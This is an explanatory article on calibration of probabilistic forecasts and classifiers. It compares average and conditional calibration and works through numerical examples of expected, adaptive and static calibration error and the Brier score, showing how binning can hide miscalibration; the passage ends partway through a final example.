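# Adaptive calibration error and related scores: average versus conditional calibration

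## What calibration means and how it is scored

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gave 20%, and so on for every probability she uses. Calibration matters most to people who act on the probability itself, such as a doctor who starts treatment when a patient's predicted risk passes 20%. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed many scores of miscalibration, which can give conflicting results for the same model because they group and average its errors differently.

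### Predicted probabilities and the calibration gap

Scoring a forecast requires an exact definition of the event it predicts. When the US National Weather Service gives a 30 percent chance of rain for Tuesday, the event is that at least 0.01 inch of rain falls at a particular point during a stated period, usually twelve hours (Marsh, 2007, *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*). The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the predicted probability Z is 0.3 in this example. A machine-learning model computes Z from an input, such as a scan or a photograph, but calibration depends only on the pairs of Z and Y.

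Now collect all the occasions on which the forecaster gives the same Z. The fraction of them on which the event happens is E[Y | Z], the expected value of Y given Z. Plotted for every Z from 0 to 1, these fractions form the calibration curve, and the calibration gap is the difference between the curve and the prediction:

r(Z) = E[Y | Z] − Z

If it rains on 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, then the gap r(0.7) is −0.1, and the forecaster overstated the chance of rain. A positive gap means that she understated it. In an illustrative curve in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht), events with a predicted probability of 0.5 happen 57% of the time, a gap of +0.07. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when E[Y | Z] = Z, so that the gap is zero at every probability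 the model gives. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and for a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal.

The gap can be small in one part of the range and large in another. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, but forecasts below 0.3 and above 0.9 were not. Overall, the forecasts were biased toward rain, significantly so from April to September.

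### Average and conditional calibration

A forecaster has average calibration if her mean predicted probability equals the overall frequency of the event, so that positive and negative gaps cancel and E[r(Z)] = 0. She has conditional calibration if the gap is zero at every predicted probability. Conditional calibration implies average calibration, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and a 70% chance on the rest, and it rains on 10% of the days in the first group and 90% of the days in the second. Her mean prediction and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, so her average calibration is perfect. But her gap is −0.2 when she predicts 30% and +0.2 when she predicts 70%, so she does not have conditional calibration.

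Medical statisticians usually check first whether a model's predictions are right on average, which they call mean calibration or calibration-in-the-large. One measure is the number of observed events divided by the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 patients the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

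In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration, the lowest of which is mean calibration. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too close to the average risk. A model for coronary artery disease failed at this level when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.63, a sign that its predictions were too close to 0 and 1. Moderate calibration is the same as conditional calibration: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event. Strong calibration requires the right frequency for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable. "Conditional" in conditional calibration therefore means given the predicted probability, not given everything known about the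 case, so a conditionally calibrated model can still give probabilities that are too high for one group of patients and too low for another.

In this literature, "average" can refer to the mean gap, E[r(Z)], where overstatements offset understatements, or to the mean size of the gap, E[|r(Z)|], which drops the signs before averaging. For the timid forecaster, the first is 0 and the second is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE), the score that machine-learning papers report most often, is an average of gap sizes. It is an attempt to measure conditional calibration, although its name suggests average calibration.

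### The true calibration error and ECE

The true calibration error is the average size of the calibration gap over the whole population of cases. It has two common forms:

L1: E[|r(Z)|]

L2: √E[r(Z)²]

Each form weights the gap at a predicted probability by how often the model gives that probability. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. A forecaster with no gap on half of her days and a gap of 0.2 on the other half has an L1 error of 0.10 and an L2 error of about 0.14. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, take the square root, as above, while Chatterjee and Barber leave it out and would give the same forecaster 0.02. Readers comparing L2 figures across papers need to check which version each one uses.

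Neither quantity can come straight from a data set. A neural network may output 0.7013 once in a whole test set, and the single outcome that goes with it is 0 or 1, which says almost nothing about the frequency at 0.7013. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give this as the reason for approximating. The usual remedy is to group similar predictions into bins and to compare the mean prediction with the observed frequency in each bin. ECE does this with equal-width bins, which cut the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of the same length:

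ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |oₘ − pₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number that fall in bin m, oₘ the observed frequency of the event in that bin and pₘ the mean predicted probability there. Suppose that a forecaster has issued 100 rain forecasts and that there are three bins:

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean predicted probability | Wet days | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
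| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.16 | +0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. The forecasts predict 5 + 10 + 24 = 39 wet days in total, and 39 days were wet, so the overall mean gap is zero. The binned L2 error for the same table is the square root of 0.50 × 0.06² + 0.30 × 0.10², or about 0.07. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the typical one.

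The ECE of 0.06 depends on both the forecasts and the three bins used here. Other bins can give a different number, and some researchers prefer equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Chance also affects the ECE, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster usually would not see exactly 5 wet days in 50 forecasts of 10%. Some papers use the name ECE for the true calibration error instead. Chatterjee and Barber do this and call the binned version binECE.

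The study of calibration began in weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950 and Allan Murphy split it into parts in 1973. Naeini and colleagues brought ECE into machine learning in 2015, using ten bins and yes-or-no outcomes. Guo and colleagues made it the standard score for neural networks in 2017, when they showed that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old five-layer one but far more confident than its accuracy justified. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer types of image model, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were both accurate and well calibrated.

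### From many classes to one yes-or-no question

A rain forecast has two outcomes, but an image classifier may choose among a thousand classes. It gives each class a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Guo and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no problem by keeping only the class with the highest probability. That probability, the model's confidence, becomes Z, and Y is 1 if the chosen class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a calibrated model, about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The ECE formula applies unchanged, with accuracy in place of observed frequency. These are called top-label scores. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists top-label calibration as the most common form for classifiers with many classes.

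Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates the ECE for nine pictures that a model labels as cat, dog or toad. The model labels one picture a cat with confidence 0.78, and the picture does show a cat, so Z = 0.78 and Y = 1. It labels another a toad with confidence 0.92, but the picture shows a dog, so Z = 0.92 and Y = 0. With five equal-width bins, the nine pairs fall into the top three, and the ECE is about 0.104. Most of it, 0.067, comes from the highest bin, where the model was right on two of three pictures with a mean confidence of 0.87.

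Reducing a prediction to its top label discards information. A third picture in Pavlovic's set shows a cat, and the model gave it 0.51 for dog, 0.44 for toad and 0.05 for cat. A top-label score uses only the 0.51 and the fact that the prediction was wrong, so it would be the same if the model had given the 0.44 to cat. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example in which a system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The patient cares a good deal about whether the 10% is right, but a top-label score does not depend on it. Class-wise scores address this by checking the probabilities of each class separately.

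### Calibration, usefulness and the Brier score

A calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that gives a 50% probability of "dog" to every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated because half of the pictures do show dogs, but they don't help the user tell which ones. A model can also have a top-label ECE of zero without distinguishing between pictures. Pavlovic points out that if 7 pictures in 10 show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

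A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking cases well but giving them the wrong probabilities. Medical researchers measure ranking, or discrimination, with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 but understated the risk of cancer. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the order of the patients, and hence the AUROC, unchanged, but no patient would then appear to need major surgery. Smaller errors can also change who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011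 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

The Brier score depends on both properties at once. It is the mean of (Z − Y)², the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, so lower is better. Murphy showed that when a forecaster uses a limited set of numbers, the score splits exactly into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes as

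Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of the event when that value was forecast. It equals the square of the L2 calibration error on the sample, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency of the event. It is large when the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the events.

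In the town where it rains on half of all days, the arithmetic for three forecasters is as follows:

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 (the timid forecaster) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (the same forecasts, recalibrated) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The timid forecaster has an L1 calibration error of 0.2 and the constant forecaster has none, so choosing by calibration error would favor the constant forecaster, which is useless. The Brier score ranks them in the opposite order. The rows also illustrate Siegert's derivation of the formula. Replacing each of the timid forecaster's forecasts with the frequency observed for that forecast lowers its Brier score by exactly the reliability term, from 0.13 to 0.09. Resolution is the difference between 0.09 and the constant forecaster's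 score of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues use a shorter version with two terms, the squared calibration error and "sharpness", which are 0.04 and 0.09 for the timid forecaster.

The split of the Brier score into three parts is exact only if the forecasts take a few distinct values. For a model with continuous output, analysts usually replace each prediction with the mean of its bin. The three parts then add up to the Brier score of these rounded predictions, which Siegert notes can differ from the score of the original predictions whenever predictions vary within a bin.

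## How an average hides errors at particular predicted probabilities

Even with an unlimited test set, which gives the exact frequency of the event at every predicted probability, two scores of the same model can differ widely. The mean gap averages the calibration gaps with their signs, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. The true calibration error drops the signs before averaging. Binned scores fall in between because they average signed gaps within each bin, then drop the signs before averaging across bins.

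### The mean gap and the variance of the gap

The squared form of the error shows exactly how much an average leaves out. Write m for the mean gap, E[r(Z)], and write each gap as m plus a deviation d, so that r(Z) = m + d. The square of the gap is then m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one takes the mean over all cases:

E[r(Z)²] = m² + Var(r(Z))

The left side is the square of the true L2 calibration error. On the right, m² is zero exactly when the model has average calibration, and the variance measures how much the gap varies across predicted probabilities. A model that overstates every probability by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, all of it in m², so its mean gap fully describes the problem. The timid forecaster has gaps of −0.2 and +0.2, so her mean gap is zero and her whole squared error of 0.04 is variance.

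The Brier score splits in the same way. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes it as the squared difference between the mean prediction and the overall frequency, plus the variance of Z − Y, and calls the first part calibration-in-the-large, as medical statisticians do. The variance of Z − Y is usually larger than the variance of the gap, because it also includes the randomness of the outcome at each predicted probability.

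### Variance between bins and within bins

Bins divide the variance of the gap further. Each bin has its own mean gap, and the gaps inside a bin scatter around that mean. By the law of total variance, the two kinds of scatter add up to the whole:

E[r(Z)²] = m² + (variance of the mean gaps between bins) + (average variance of the gap within bins)

The observed frequency in a bin minus the mean prediction there equals the mean of r(Z) over the bin. The squared binned L2 error is therefore the average of the squared bin means, which equals the sum of the first two terms. Chatterjee and Barber derive the equivalent result that the squared error missed by a set of bins equals the average variance of the gap within them. A score of average calibration thus includes only the first term, and a binned score includes the first two but not the third, even with unlimited data.

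For the 100 rain forecasts in three bins, the mean gap was zero and the bins had gaps of +0.06, 0 and −0.10, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.0048. The third can't be calculated from the table. The 50 forecasts in the lowest bin averaged 0.10, and 8 of those days were wet. If the forecaster said 5% on 25 of the days, including all 8 wet ones, and 15% on the other 25, the gaps at those two probabilities would be +0.27 and −0.15, but the bin's row in the table would be the same.

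Absolute values do not split into parts this way, but the L1 scores follow the same order. The absolute mean gap is at most the binned L1 error, which is at most the true L1 error.

### A model with an ECE of 0.003 and a true error of 0.465

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019), which proposed adaptive calibration error, gives an extreme example in a few lines of code. A two-class classifier answers 1,000 questions. It gives 450 answers with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right.

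| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × size of gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 450 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.234 | 0.1217 |
| 0.58 | 550 | 1 | +0.42 | 0.231 | 0.0970 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.55 | −0.003 (mean) | 0.465 (sum) | 0.2187 (sum) |

With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean confidence in that bin is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.58 = 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003, while the true L1 error is 0.465. The squared L2 error is 0.2187, the sum of m² (0.000009), the variance between bins (0) and the variance within the occupied bin (0.218691). The L2 error is therefore about 0.468.

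The confidences in this example are very informative, because anyone who knew the calibration curve could reverse all 1,000 answers given at 0.52 and get every one right.

The Brier score does not reveal the fault either. Here it is also 0.2187, all of it from miscalibration, because the outcome is certain at each confidence. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 0.55 would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse Brier score, 0.2475.

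Nixon and colleagues concede that such cancellation may not always reduce a badly calibrated model's ECE to zero. But they worry that when one model or training method has a lower ECE than another, readers can't easily tell whether its calibration is better or its errors merely cancel more.

### Why bins never raise the error

That a binned score cannot exceed the true error follows from Jensen's inequality, which holds that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Absolute value and squaring are both convex. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) has a short proof for the L1 score. For a bin B,

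|E[r(Z) | Z in B]| ≤ E[|r(Z)| | Z in B]

The left side is the absolute value of the mean gap in the bin, and the right side is the mean of the absolute gaps. Multiplying both sides by the share of predictions in the bin and summing over bins gives the binned L1 error on the left and the true L1 error on the right. The same steps with squares in place of absolute values give the L2 version.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which the binned error equals the true calibration error. For the L1 error, the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency must never change sign within a bin, and for the L2 error it must be constant within each bin. A real model's gap is rarely constant over a tenth of the probability range, so a binned L2 score with unlimited data is nearly always too low.

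Splitting a bin cannot lower the score. The mean gap of the whole bin is the weighted average of the mean gaps of its parts, so Jensen's inequality applies to the parts as it did to the individual predictions. Kumar and colleagues describe the same result in terms of models, where a coarse binning is a binned version of a finer one and binning cannot increase the error.

The rule covers only splits, where every new bin lies inside an old one. It doesn't mean that a larger number of bins always gives a higher score, as different numbers of equal-width bins show for the 1,000 answers:

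| Number of bins | Are 0.52 and 0.58 in the same bin? | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 0.003 |
| 11 | No | 0.465 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.003 |
| 15 | No | 0.465 |
| 20 | No | 0.465 |

Going from ten bins to twenty splits each bin in half, which cannot lower the score. Twelve bins do not split the eleven bins in this way, so the score can fall, and it drops back to 0.003. ECE is usually computed with ten or fifteen bins, and here one of those choices makes the model look almost perfectly calibrated while the other makes it look terribly calibrated.

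### A hidden error for any set of bins

Using 15 bins catches this particular error, and 100 bins might catch most others, but no fixed set of bins catches every error. Kumar and colleagues show that for any bins chosen in advance, there is a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49.

In this construction, a model's outputs are spread evenly over a narrow range, for example from 0.49 to 0.51. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, so the outputs fall into two bins, with mean predictions of 0.495 and 0.505. In the lower bin, the event always happens for the lowest 49.5% of outputs (0.49 to 0.49495) and never for the rest. In the upper bin, it always happens for the lowest 50.5% and never for the rest. The observed frequency in each bin then equals the mean prediction, so both bins have a gap of zero. But at any single output the true frequency is 0 or 1 while the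 prediction is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the gap is at least 0.49.

With more bins, one can repeat the pattern inside each bin. The argument holds for both the L1 and L2 errors, and for equal-count bins too, but only if the bins are fixed before the outcomes are chosen. For a given set of outcomes, fine enough bins would reveal the error.

### From one bin to ever finer bins

If a single bin covers the whole range, its L1 error is the absolute value of the overall mean gap, |E[r(Z)]|, which is the score of average calibration. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, a forecaster randomly predicts 1/4 or 3/4 for the toss of a fair coin. The one-bin error is 0, but the true L1 error is 1/4. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the general intuition that with fewer bins, more predictions share each bin and their errors offset each other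 more.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that if the calibration curve is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, then with unlimited data the binned error approaches the true error as the width of the widest bin shrinks to zero. Chatterjee and Barber give a convergence rate for the squared error. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of predicted probability, it varies by at most L/K within one of K equal-width bins. A quantity confined to a range of width w has variance at most w²/4, so K bins underestimate the squared error by at most L²/(4K²). For L = 1, the underestimate is at most 0.0025 with ten bins and about 0.0006 with twenty.

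The bound is of little use when the curve jumps. In the 1,000 answers, the gap rises by 0.94 between predicted probabilities of 0.52 and 0.58, which requires an L of about 15.7. The bound for ten bins is then 0.61, nearly three times the entire squared error.

Chatterjee and Barber also describe a case between these two, in which predictions are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and the gap flips between +0.2 and −0.2 through m full cycles. The true squared error is 0.04, however fast the gap flips. Complete cycles within a bin cancel, so only incomplete cycles at the bin's edges contribute, and the squared error measured with K bins is at most 0.04 × K/m. With 100 cycles and ten bins, this bound is 0.004, a tenth of the true value. To detect the rest, the analyst would need to know roughly how fast the gap flips, which is what they are trying to find out.

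It is less clear how often real models behave like this. Chatterjee and Barber expect mild behavior from standard classifiers, whose outputs are usually smooth or monotone. The best evidence that bins hide something in practice comes from Kumar and colleagues. They recalibrated an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on 20,000 ImageNet images, chose equal-count bins with another 5,000 and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. The L2 error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Some of the increase may be noise, which tends to raise binned scores on a finite test set. On the smaller CIFAR-10 set, the L2 results were similar but the L1 results were inconclusive.

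Vaicenavicius and colleagues show the two effects competing in a simulation of a miscalibrated model with a known true error of about 0.56. Binned estimates fell both above and below this value, and underestimates became more likely as the number of predictions per bin grew. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* therefore warns against using a small, fixed number of bins on a large data set, which can make an unsafe model look better than it is.

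### What a small conditional error guarantees

The different scores fall into one chain, which holds for every model and every set of bins:

size of the mean gap ≤ binned L1 error ≤ true L1 error ≤ true L2 error

Each step follows from Jensen's inequality. For the 1,000 answers and ten bins, the four numbers are 0.003, 0.003, 0.465 and 0.468. If one number is low, every number to its left is therefore low too, but the numbers to its right can still be high. For example, if a model's true L1 error is 0.02, its mean prediction is within 0.02 of the overall frequency, and any binned L1 error is at most 0.02.

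For some purposes, a mean gap of zero between predicted risks and outcomes is enough. A hospital planning its beds for the coming year needs the total number of admissions, and a model with a mean gap of zero predicts that total correctly even if it is wrong at particular levels of risk. A doctor who treats only patients above a certain risk also needs the predictions to be accurate near that threshold.

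### The cost to someone who acts above a threshold

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, measure the difference by the losses that result from decisions. A person acts if the predicted probability is at least some threshold t. The loss is t if they act and the event does not happen, and 1 − t if they fail to act and it does. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 thus counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless treatment.

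If the true frequency at some prediction is q, the average loss is t(1 − q) from acting and (1 − t)q from not acting. The difference is t − q, so acting is the right choice exactly when q is at least t. The person does not know q and uses Z instead, which leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between Z and q. The extra loss is then |q − t|, which is at most |q − Z|. Averaged over all cases, the extra loss from relying on the predictions is therefore at most the true L1 error, whatever the threshold.

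Neither the mean gap nor a binned score gives such a guarantee. Take the 1,000 answers again, with a user who relies on an answer if its confidence reaches her threshold:

| Threshold | Answers she relies on | Mistakes | Extra loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | All 1,000 | 450 wrong answers accepted | 0.225 |
| 0.55 | The 550 at 0.58 | None | 0 |
| 0.60 | None | 550 right answers rejected | 0.22 |

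The extra loss is below 0.465 in every row, but in two rows it is more than 70 times the ten-bin ECE. The middle row shows that a large error can also be harmless for a particular user. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives a similar example, a model that predicts 0.45 when the true frequency is 0.05 and 0.55 when it is 0.95. Its binned error with three equal-width bins is 0, but its true L1 error is 0.4. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each prediction is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. A user with a threshold of 0.6 never acts, even in the half of cases where the event is 95% likely.

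The bound can also be almost exact. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens 75% of the time, and the forecaster says 0.74 whenever it is going to happen and 0.76 whenever it isn't. The mean gap and the ten-bin ECE are both 0.005, but the true L1 error is 0.385. A person with a threshold of 0.75 acts only when the event isn't going to happen, and loses 0.375 on average. They would lose half as much if the forecaster always said 0.75, and nothing if they reversed their rule and acted only on the 0.74 forecasts.

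Researchers disagree about such cases. A change of 0.01 in the predictions raises the L1 error from 0 to 0.385. Some consider a measure that jumps this way defective and prefer the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model, which is at most 0.01 here. Rossellini and colleagues reply that the loss jumps too, so a measure that stays small doesn't help the person who bears the loss. In 100 simulated data sets with a known calibration curve and a threshold of 0.35, they found that a small L1 error went with a small extra loss, while the distance had a noisy and at times negligible relationship with the extra loss.

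They accept that the L1 error sets an unrealistic standard, because it compares the user with the best possible rule, even one as strange as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. If the comparison is limited to monotone rules, a weaker requirement is enough. Their cutoff calibration error adds up the signed gaps over an interval of predictions, weighting each gap by how often the prediction occurs, and takes the largest absolute total over all intervals. These include the intervals from a threshold up to 1, which contain exactly the cases a person acts on. The extra loss compared with the best monotone rule is at most twice this error. For the 1,000 answers, the error is 0.234 and comes from an interval that contains only the answers at 0.52, so it reveals the miscalibration there that the ten bins hide.

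*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) recalls a classic result that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no one who relies on them alone could gain by switching to a different action at some predicted value. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. According to Rossellini and colleagues, it lies between the square of the true L1 error and that error itself. For the 1,000 answers, the gain must therefore be at least 0.216 for some decision. It is 0.45 for guessing whether each answer is right, because a user who trusts every confidence above one half guesses correctly 55% of the time but could do so every time.

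A decision-maker can recover the loss from miscalibration if she learns the calibration gap at each predicted probability and corrects for it. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that recalibrating a model and then applying the optimal threshold gives the highest utility of any rule that uses only the predicted probability. Any remaining loss comes from differences between cases with the same predicted probability.

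## Adaptive calibration error and its variants

Binning hides calibration errors when overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin and their errors offset each other. Equal-width bins make this likely for a confident model, because most of its predictions fall into one or two bins. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) of Nixon and colleagues instead sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. It also covers the predicted probabilities of all classes, not only the chosen class.

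### How to compute ACE

Suppose a classifier has K classes and the test set has n cases. The analyst chooses a number of groups R and then follows these steps:

1. Take the probabilities that the model gave to one class, one for each test case.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Cut the sorted list into R groups of equal count.
4. In each group, subtract the mean predicted probability from the fraction of cases that really belong to the class, and drop the sign.
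5. Average the R results.
6. Repeat for every class and average over the K classes.

As a formula, with oᵣₖ for the observed frequency of class k in group r and pᵣₖ for the mean probability given to it there:

ACE = (1 / KR) × Σₖ Σᵣ |oᵣₖ − pᵣₖ|

Nixon and colleagues call oᵣₖ an accuracy, but it is the frequency of the class in the group, whether or not the model chose that class. Here is the calculation for the class "cat" with twelve pictures and three groups:

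| Group | Probabilities given to "cat" | Mean | Cats | Frequency | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Middle four | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Highest four | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.85 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The average gap for "cat" is 0.11. If the same steps give 0.07 for "dog" and 0.09 for "toad", the ACE is 0.09.

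The formula doesn't specify what to do when the cases don't divide evenly into groups. For example, 1,000 test cases make 15 groups of 66 with 10 left over, and programs handle those 10 differently.

Static calibration error (SCE), from the same paper, differs from ACE only in its bins. It uses M equal-width bins for each class and weights each gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

SCE = (1 / K) × Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / n) × |oₘₖ − pₘₖ|

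ACE needs no such weights because each of its groups holds the same share, 1/R. For the twelve pictures, suppose the two cats in the middle group have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50. Three equal-width bins then hold six, two and four pictures, and the SCE for "cat" is 0.16 instead of 0.11. It is higher because the equal-width bins separate 0.40 and 0.50 from 0.10 and 0.20. In the equal-count group, the understatement for the two cats partly offsets the overstatement for the two other pictures.

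### Nearly empty bins and the origin of equal-count binning

Neural networks tend to report probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nixon and colleagues tested a classifier on 12,000 pictures of clothing and found that the vast majority of its class probabilities were near one of these two values. Nearly all of the predictions in a top-label score are therefore close to 1. The highest of K probabilities also can't be below 1/K, so a two-class model leaves the lower half of the bins empty. According to Nixon and colleagues, one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically account for most of the ECE.

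In class-wise scores, most predicted probabilities are near 0. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) uses the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An accurate classifier gives a particular class a probability near 1 for about one picture in 1,000 and a probability near 0 for almost all others. With 15 equal-width bins, the lowest bin therefore has about 999 times the weight of the highest, and the score mostly measures calibration near 0.

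Equal-count bins are older than ACE. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, had the same difficulty with models that label the words of a sentence. Such models are usually almost certain whether a word is, say, a singular noun, so evenly spaced bins left too few predictions in the middle of the range to estimate the observed frequencies there precisely. They proposed "adaptive binning", in which the analyst fixes the number of predictions per bin, β, instead of the width. The standard error of the observed frequency p in a bin is then √(p(1 − p)/β), which is at most 0.5/√β. This limit is 0.05 for β = 100 and about 0.007 for the β = 5,000 used in their experiments.

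Their algorithm has a rule for leftovers, which is to merge a short last bin into the one before it and weight the bins by size. It then takes the square root of the weighted mean squared gap:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (oₘ − pₘ)² )

This is a binned estimate of the L2 error. Nguyen and O'Connor used two models to predict whether each of 100,000 tweets had originally contained a smiling emoticon. Naive Bayes, the older method, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 73.8%, against 72.9% for logistic regression, but its RMS calibration error was 0.105, against 0.041. They considered the fair choice of bin size a major unsolved issue, since bins that are too large make a model look better calibrated than it is, and bins that are too small make it look worse.

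*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) applied the RMS score to image classifiers, using only the top label and about 100 predictions per bin. It also reported the version with absolute gaps, which it calls MAD calibration error. Half of the test images belonged to none of the classes the model knew, so every answer to those images was wrong. For a classifier of house numbers, the RMS error was 22.3% and the MAD error 10.9%. The two would be equal if the gap had the same size in every bin, so a ratio of two means that the miscalibration was concentrated in some bins. After further training taught the model to be unsure about unfamiliar images, the errors fell to 4.8% and 2.4%.

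ACE combines Nguyen and O'Connor's binning method with a separate calculation for each class. Nguyen and O'Connor also scored every class, but in their main comparison of word-labelling models they pooled the probabilities of all 47 labels into one list before sorting.

### When equal-count bins help and when they hurt

In the example with 1,000 answers, 450 wrong at a confidence of 0.52 and 550 right at 0.58, the true L1 error is 0.465 and ten equal-width bins give 0.003. Equal-count bins do far better:

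| Equal-count bins | Answers per bin | Bin with both confidences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 450 at 0.52 and 50 at 0.58 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 at 0.52 and 50 at 0.58 | 0.423 |
| 20 | 50 | None | 0.465 |

With ten bins, the lowest four contain only answers at 0.52 and have a gap of −0.52, and the highest five contain only answers at 0.58 and have a gap of +0.42. In the fifth bin, the mean confidence is 0.55 and half of the answers are right, so the gap is −0.05. The average absolute gap is (4 × 0.52 + 0.05 + 5 × 0.42) / 10 = 0.423. Two bins give the same figure because the same 50 answers at 0.58 share a bin with answers at 0.52. In a bin of their own, those 50 answers would add 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021 to the score. In the shared bin, they add nothing and cancel 0.021 of the opposite error, so the score is 0.042 lower. With twenty bins, an edge falls between the 450th and 451st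 answers, so no errors cancel.

These are top-label figures, but ACE over both classes is the same, because in a two-class model the probability of the second class is one minus that of the first.

Equal-count bins work here because the two confidences are close together and each has plenty of answers. They can fail where predictions are sparse. Suppose that a classifier with many classes gives another 1,000 answers:

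| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 30 | +0.3 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 20 | −0.3 |
| 0.99 | 900 | 891 | 0 |

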